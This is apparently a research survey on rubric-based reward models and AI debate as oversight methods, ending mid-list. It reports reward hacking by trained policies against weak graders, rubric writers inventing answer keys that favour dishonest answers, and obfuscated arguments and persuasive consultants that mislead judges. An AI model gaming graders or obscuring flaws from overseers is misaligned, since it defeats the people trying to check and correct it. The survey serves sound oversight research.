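Reference answers improved the results somewhat. The researchers tested their models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training with rubrics based on reference answers gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them and 34.8% for the physicians' own. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without references, the score was 34.2%, so a better rubric writer can make up for much of the lack of references. Training with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric gave 23.9%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the paper's main test results, so some of the improvement may reflect that grader's biases.

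Without a reference answer, using a rubric can make a judge less accurate than using none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o pick the better of two responses in 350 pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% with rubrics written from the question alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when the rubric writer also saw eight sample responses. The researchers then split any criterion that more than two of the samples met, and removed criteria that overlapped or favoured a weaker model's work over a stronger one's, which raised accuracy to 73.3%. Half of the samples came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and may have served as rough reference answers.

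A model that writes a rubric can also invent an answer key where none exists. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks whose supplied documents cannot support the conclusion the question demands. One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents gave no such probability and reported no trials of preventing infection. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if missing evidence meant zero probability. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be estimated scored 36.

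The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. A strong model that could read the rubric found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates depend heavily on how another model decides what counts as dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, three setups of this checking model gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. On the same 45 tasks, the strong model never found such an answer when the rubric was based on the hidden list of claims that the evidence permits.

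### Four rewards on the same questions

In *ARES* (May 2026), Li, Bao and colleagues compared rubrics with other ways of grading. They had language models turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and its own rubric. They then trained a small Qwen model on these questions four times, changing only the information given to the judge. The general rubric used the same broad criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, for every question. The last column shows the average without IFEval, the test of format constraints.

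| What the judge had | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric or reference | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| General rubric | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |

Question-specific rubrics had the best average, but only because of IFEval. On the other six tests together, the four rewards ended within a point of one another. The IFEval result makes sense, since a criterion can require exactly three paragraphs, which a judge that rewards similarity to a reference answer may overlook.

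On HealthBench, the question-specific rubrics did worse than no rubric, although the model that wrote them had also written the reference answers. The judge that was given the reference answers directly did best. Li and colleagues recommend question-specific rubrics based on their performance across tasks, but an overseer who cares about one kind of task should compare rewards on that kind of task.

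### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

Zhou's plain judge accepted more wrong answers once a policy had trained against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) tested whether a rubric prevents this. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with one run per subject using a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one using a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

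Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
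| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| HealthBench score at the start, peak and end | 21%, 29%, 28% | 21%, 32%, 32% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the panel thought the answers had not done. This share rose similarly in medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong grader, it showed no upward trend.

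Part of the rise may come from how the researchers measured it. Answers vary from one check to the next, so a grader will sometimes, by chance, credit a criterion it did not credit before. Once a policy stops improving, these accidents make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the total number of wrong credits stays the same. But in the medical run with the weak grader, the HealthBench scores also fell after step 200. Those scores came from a different grader and different rubrics, so that policy probably did get somewhat worse.

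The panel's verdict is a stronger opinion, not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,000 criteria per subject, measuring agreement by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and weights passes and fails equally. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, and their unanimous rejections scored about 80. The strong training grader also scored 80, while the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure the panel was no better than the strong grader, so some of the credits the panel rejected in that grader's runs may have been correct.

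Requiring all three models to reject a credit makes the count conservative, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all three share. The comparison with the experts also cannot show how well the panel judges answers from models trained to score well with a grader, because the experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models that weren't trained against these rubrics.

### Three kinds of grading error

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each credit was given, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below show the three kinds on the bicarbonate rubric.

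| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36% | The criterion asks for the patient's weight and all his blood values. The answer uses only the weight. |
| The grader credits something the answer left unsaid | 35% | The answer recommends a partial dose without a reason. The grader assumes the reason was to avoid correcting too fast. |
| The grader accepts something related but different | 29% | The answer warns about a side effect of bicarbonate. The grader counts this as the risk of correcting too fast. |

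The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both and barely changed during training. A better grader therefore makes fewer errors but still makes every kind. Splitting a criterion that has several requirements might prevent some errors of the first kind, though the researchers did not test this.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

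Even a perfect grader can reward the wrong things if the rubric leaves out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

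| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's. They contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of false claims did not rise as answers met more of the criteria.

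*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some require the answer to include two names for the injury at least twice each, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two others call for a brief answer that keeps to the age range.

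The judges without the rubric, however, were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions describe the trained model's weakness almost exactly, so they may have increased the judges' preference for the original. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5% of the weight covers errors and unwanted content, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller drop fits the explanation that the rubrics reward including too much, but the researchers didn't change the rubrics to test it.

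*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics, then graded it against both HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question and a set of criteria agreed among physicians, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. Its score on the detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' shared criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the shared criteria for that case.

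When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can make up for a missing decision by adding easier material. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. An overseer can run this test on any rubric without an answer key, as long as someone can tell which advice matters most.

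### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric still in the prompt.
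3. Calculate it again for the same answers with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3.

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy, without seeing the rubric, becomes more likely to write the answers it would write if it could see the rubric. Those answers are a useful target because even the untrained model met most of the criteria when it could read them. On the medical rubrics, the panel gave it 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without.

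Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then stalled or widened, while the grader's score kept rising until the end. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for stopping at the highest training reward.

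An overseer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, without another judge. But the gap only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. The evidence also comes from one family of models, with a single run for each configuration.

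### Grouping, dropping and repairing criteria

One remedy is to group criteria so that a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric grouped the formula, the dose and the reason for partial correction. A reply that met every criterion except the dose would then earn 0.49 instead of 0.81. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that grouping the existing criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' shared criteria. The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer has certain serious faults, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the shared criteria, against 26.0 for the weighted sum, and its score on the detailed criteria also rose.

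That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection kept the score above 54.1 and did about as well as the new method on the detailed criteria. However, it lowered accuracy on a medical exam by almost six points. A developer with good example answers may therefore not need a rubric reward for this task.

Yang and colleagues tried a simpler change, dropping a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a question are still scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening with a bulleted summary, then earns a reward only some of the time. GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader, scored the policy on separate test questions. The table compares no dropout with dropping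 about half of the criteria. It gives each run's best score and its average late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout: best, late | Half dropped: best, late |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, medicine | 31.2, 28.2 | 31.5, 30.1 |
| 8B model, science | 67.5, 50.4 | 69.8, 57.4 |
| 4B model, medicine | 27.9, 23.2 | 28.8, 26.2 |
| 4B model, science | 63.2, 41.6 | 63.4, 43.7 |

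Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, stopping at the best point without dropout would have beaten the late average with dropout. But a developer can find that point only with the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, or some other signal.

The medical gains may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with half of the criteria dropped, and the second run's late average was 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. They did not repeat the science runs, but the 8B model's seven-point gain on science is larger than this variation. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and so did a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

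Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a habit after the other is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late average by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from comparing the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

Grouping and dropout can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris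 in Asia got full marks until the revision added a check.

With hardly any more criteria than the originals, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of producing actual faulty answers. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style.

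The researchers did not track whether reward and quality diverged during training, so the evidence that repairing the rubric prevents reward hacking is indirect. The method also depends on a judge that can recognise defects without an answer key. That is easy when an answer says Paris is in Asia, but a judge without accurate information about bicarbonate dosing may miss a dangerous answer or add a false criterion to the rubric.

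## Debate before a judge who lacks the answer

A judge who knows too little about bicarbonate dosing to notice a dangerous answer might still recognise the danger once somebody points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving a second model a reason to point it out. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, models trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth, even to a judge who knows much less than they do.

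### How a dispute narrows to one step

Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices and the judge has time to read only one. Debater A says they total $500,000, and debater B says this is wrong. A must state the totals of the first 512 invoices and the other 512, and the judge checks that the two add up to $500,000. B picks the half whose total it disputes, and A splits that half again. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge reads.

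If A's total is wrong, at least one of A's two subtotals must be wrong. If B has done the sums, B can pick a half with a wrong subtotal every time, and the last invoice will show a different amount from the one A stated. If A's total is right and A gives the true subtotals, the last invoice will match whatever B picks. The judge only has to check ten additions and one invoice to settle whether A's total for all 1,024 invoices is right.

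*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the general result from complexity theory that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include determining which player can force a win in many board games. Working that out directly may mean examining an enormous number of continuations, but a debate follows only one.

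The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Even in the invoice example, B has to know all the subtotals. On harder problems, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out to remove this limitation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their version, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

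### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

B wins the invoice debate because it can tell which half is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when it can't, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose A defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. B knows that the conclusion is false but cannot find the bad step. If B challenges a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 999 times in 1,000. The judge can't take B's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

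Such an argument can be much easier to write than to refute. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) mentions a debater who splits a simple arithmetic claim into subclaims about discrete logarithms, which are so hard to compute that some encryption relies on that difficulty.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover–estimator debate, which changes what the opponent has to do:

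1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how probable each subclaim is.
3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and this becomes the next claim.
4. The process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. The estimator does well if its probabilities were accurate, and the prover does well if it exposed a bad one.

The estimator can doubt the conclusion without locating the flaw by giving each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then holds with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A prover who also doesn't know where the flaw is cannot tell which estimate to challenge.

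But an honest prover with a sound argument of 1,000 steps could receive the same estimates, and its true conclusion would also look only 37% likely. The guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must have little effect on the verdict on the main claim. The claim must also break down, within a manageable number of levels, into pieces that somebody can check, and the estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy. Stability may be the hardest condition to meet, since some true claims may have only long, fragile arguments.

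Guan and Hou tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both roles on questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, but the training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, the provers earned hardly any reward, and their subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure, but they also list small models and shallow debates as limitations. Because these models could not learn the game, and Guan and Hou did not test arguments with hidden flaws, the experiment leaves open whether the game defeats obfuscation.

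### The experiments up to 2024

In the first tests with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave participants hard questions from QuALITY along with short arguments for opposing answers. The arguments did not make participants more accurate, whether they lasted one turn or two.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who had to rely on what the debaters quoted. The debaters were also human, mostly from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and significantly less often in consultancy, an alternative the study introduced in which a single expert argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Consultancy imitates ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model makes its case without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy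 arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Consultancy has since become the usual baseline, but its design makes it easy to beat. The consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it would score 50%. In a fairer version, open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always believes it scores as well as the model does.

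In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models and again hid the story from the judges. The table gives the judges' accuracy with the most persuasive models.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, because extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, identifies this as the pattern researchers hope to see.

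These gains could come from the contest between the debaters or just from the quotations, since any relevant passage helps a judge who cannot see the story. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate did little better on these tasks than letting the judge answer alone. It sometimes lowered accuracy, either when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or when it was the same model. When models could choose which answer to defend, wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

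All these models are now several generations old. Their results remain useful mainly because they left open the question of when a debate can help a judge who already has all the material.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compares debate with open consultancy. In the debate, one copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a coding problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Both argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

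The coding problems were 976 programming-contest tasks from CodeContests+. The puzzles were the 120 in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, which involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked anything out for itself.

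| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
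| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, and the small differences in the last two may be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the original prompt had made the judge too strict in the consultancy condition.

Where debate helped, the judges' false-positive rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Unlike the other two judges, Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the most common effect of debate was to make it accept more of them.

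*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers, describes one of the successes. The task was to construct a tree, a branching structure of n nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposer's program declared the task impossible only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1 and suggested testing three nodes with a sum of 3. As with the invoices, this gave the judge a small sum to check by hand instead of a whole program. The whole tree counts as a subtree of size 3 and the other two nodes add at least 1 each, so the smallest possible sum is 5, and the judge rejected the program.

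In one of the failures, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge made a table of checks, and in the row for n = 0 it cited a special case that the program did not contain. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of simply believing it. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

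Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more. The gpt-oss judge's score hardly changed even though its checking fell from 82% to 31%, so checking may not have helped it much. The pairings where debate helped also involved the most capable models. Five pairings are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers present their conditions as a hypothesis.

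The critics in this experiment had no reason to mislead, because they could agree with the proposer and nobody trained or rewarded them for winning. In the successful pairings, the macro-F1 of a judge who had heard the critic was within three points of the critic's. An overseer who trusted the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdicts. The judge becomes important when the critic might lie, and this experiment did not test that case.

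Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement did as well as judges who read the full debate, and the two gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique takes less work to produce, so an overseer who only wants a verdict can skip the rebuttals. On the coding tasks, giving judges two independent consultants instead of a debate did not produce the same gains.

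Maths problems with a single final answer were poorly suited to debate. In pilot debates, the proposer often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could then correctly point out a faulty step and lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

### People judging claims they have opinions about

People have few prior opinions about code and puzzles. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged whether claims were true before and after questioning either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single consultant. The models could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

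Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Separating the consultancy sessions by what the consultant argued for shows two large, opposite effects that mostly cancel out in the average.

| What people heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 63% | 70% |
| A consultant arguing for the correct verdict | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong verdict | 61% | 37% |

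People mostly moved towards whatever the consultant argued for. They were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 70% of the time, they would be right in 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 = 70% of cases, the same as with debate. With a more reliable consultant, they would do better than with debate. Debate is therefore most valuable to an overseer who doesn't know how reliable a system is, because it avoids the fall to 37% when the system is wrong.

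Debate raised the accuracy of both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63% to 56% but raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy may be due to chance.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people with a consultant, GPT-4, that was right most of the time. They asked 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each person saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got research questions from GPT-4 that were meant to help them check its answer.

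People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so their research did no better than accepting every answer. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though more so when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. Specialists judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

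A smaller experiment by the same team came closer to debate. After chatting with GPT-3.5, people answered 69% of the questions correctly. A second group also read one argument for each option and scored 73%. The model alone scored 75%, so the opposing arguments at best helped people match the model.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the conversations from the first sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had scored higher than either the model or people alone. On the MMLU exam questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy improves scores, but it provides no oversight of a model that knows more than the person on every question. It would not explain the gains on QuALITY, where people had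 no time to read the whole story.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people and language models as judges of the same debates. The debates covered ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Each person judged one debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false general belief about the technology.

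People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from random guessing on two-option questions, so part of its 16-point rise may not be due to the arguments. Two other groups read a debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was statistically significant. Together, these results suggest that debate helps, but by less than 16 points.

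The language models that served as judges usually knew the facts already. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and that of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A judge who already knows the answer has little to gain and can be persuaded to accept a wrong one, and a very weak judge may be unable to tell which argument is better.

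Combining judges helped people more than it helped language models. When the researchers pooled people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. No method of combining language models significantly improved on their accuracy before the debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The drop came mainly from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the correct general belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 93% to 82%.

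### Picking the answer that survives

Most of these studies measured whether the judge became more accurate, but a developer may care more about which answers a debate selects. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured this in 2026 without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then selected the best-scoring of several solutions, as Zhou did with code, and checked it against audit labels.

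The experiment used 28 questions, including coding tasks, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean. When solutions were selected only on the judge's opinion of them, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the coding tasks, it favored solutions that looked better to the judge but were less often correct. This effect disappeared when the judge also read a critique. Adding a rebuttal to the critique raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better.

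The contest itself seemed to matter little, since selecting the most damaging of several critiques gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary one. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest added little except on coding tasks with rebuttals. The experiment used so few questions that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The critics also had to write without reasoning first, and they often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which may have made the judge trust them less.

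One of the published critiques shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critique gave no case where the formula failed, and the judge put the solution's chance of being correct at 59%. A stronger critique applied the formula to a tree with two branches of one step each and stated that the answer was 4 while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate dropped to zero.

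The formula is wrong there, but the critic is wrong too. The tree is a line of three points, and the walk starts in the middle. The walk takes one step to reach an end and, on average, four more to reach the other end, so the correct answer is 5. The judge had to reply with a single word and could not do this calculation. An invented counterexample to a correct solution would presumably have persuaded it just as well. In another test, on the coding tasks, the researchers let the judge reason before answering, and their conclusions about the critics barely changed.

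### What a judge learns from a speaker who is paid to win

Arcadia Alignment did not allow its critics to concede. Such a critic objects to right and wrong answers alike, so the judge can learn nothing from the objection itself, only from the evidence the critic gives for it. For example, a valid counterexample proves that a program is wrong, regardless of who supplies it or why.

The lack of a counterexample is also evidence, and its strength depends on how good the critic is. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the critic finds a valid counterexample to 60% of the wrong ones. A judge who checks every counterexample and accepts whatever survives will accept all the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. If the task is so hard that the critic finds only 10% of the errors, the probability is 0.53, hardly better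 than before the debate. For this judge, the true-positive rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is the share of errors the critic misses, so:

discrimination = the share of wrong answers that the critic can refute

An obfuscated argument lowers this number because the critic cannot pin down its errors. If the judge doesn't check counterexamples, and invented ones also persuade it to reject 30% of the right answers, discrimination falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Many tasks offer nothing as decisive as a failing input. When two models disagree about whether a research plan is promising, the judge may have to weigh one plausible argument against another, which is much the same position as judging a single plausible answer.

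An overseer can use a small set of labelled answers to estimate how often the critic succeeds and how often the judge accepts a false objection. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit before anyone relies on debate. The estimate may become inaccurate if the verdicts are used to reward the proposer, because the proposer then gains most from errors that its critic cannot demonstrate.

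## Training a model through debate with a weaker judge

A critic trained alongside the proposer may learn to demonstrate more of the proposer's errors. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but for years researchers mostly tested it on models that had not been trained to debate.

### Training debaters to defend assigned answers

Ansh Radhakrishnan trained debaters in 2023 and found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first significant gain. They used questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, and told each debater which of two answers to defend. The debater, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two versions of each speech. A variant of DPO then trained it to favor the version that left the judge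 more confident in its side. This reward did not use the correct answers.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself.

The study found little evidence that the debaters' replies to each other mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's speeches. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates.

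Arnesen and colleagues measured whether the judge picked the right side. Their debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the training could not teach them to give correct answers. A developer usually wants the model's own answers to improve, and for that the model must choose which answer to defend.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment of this kind. The task was competition mathematics, and each round went as follows:

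1. The solver reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
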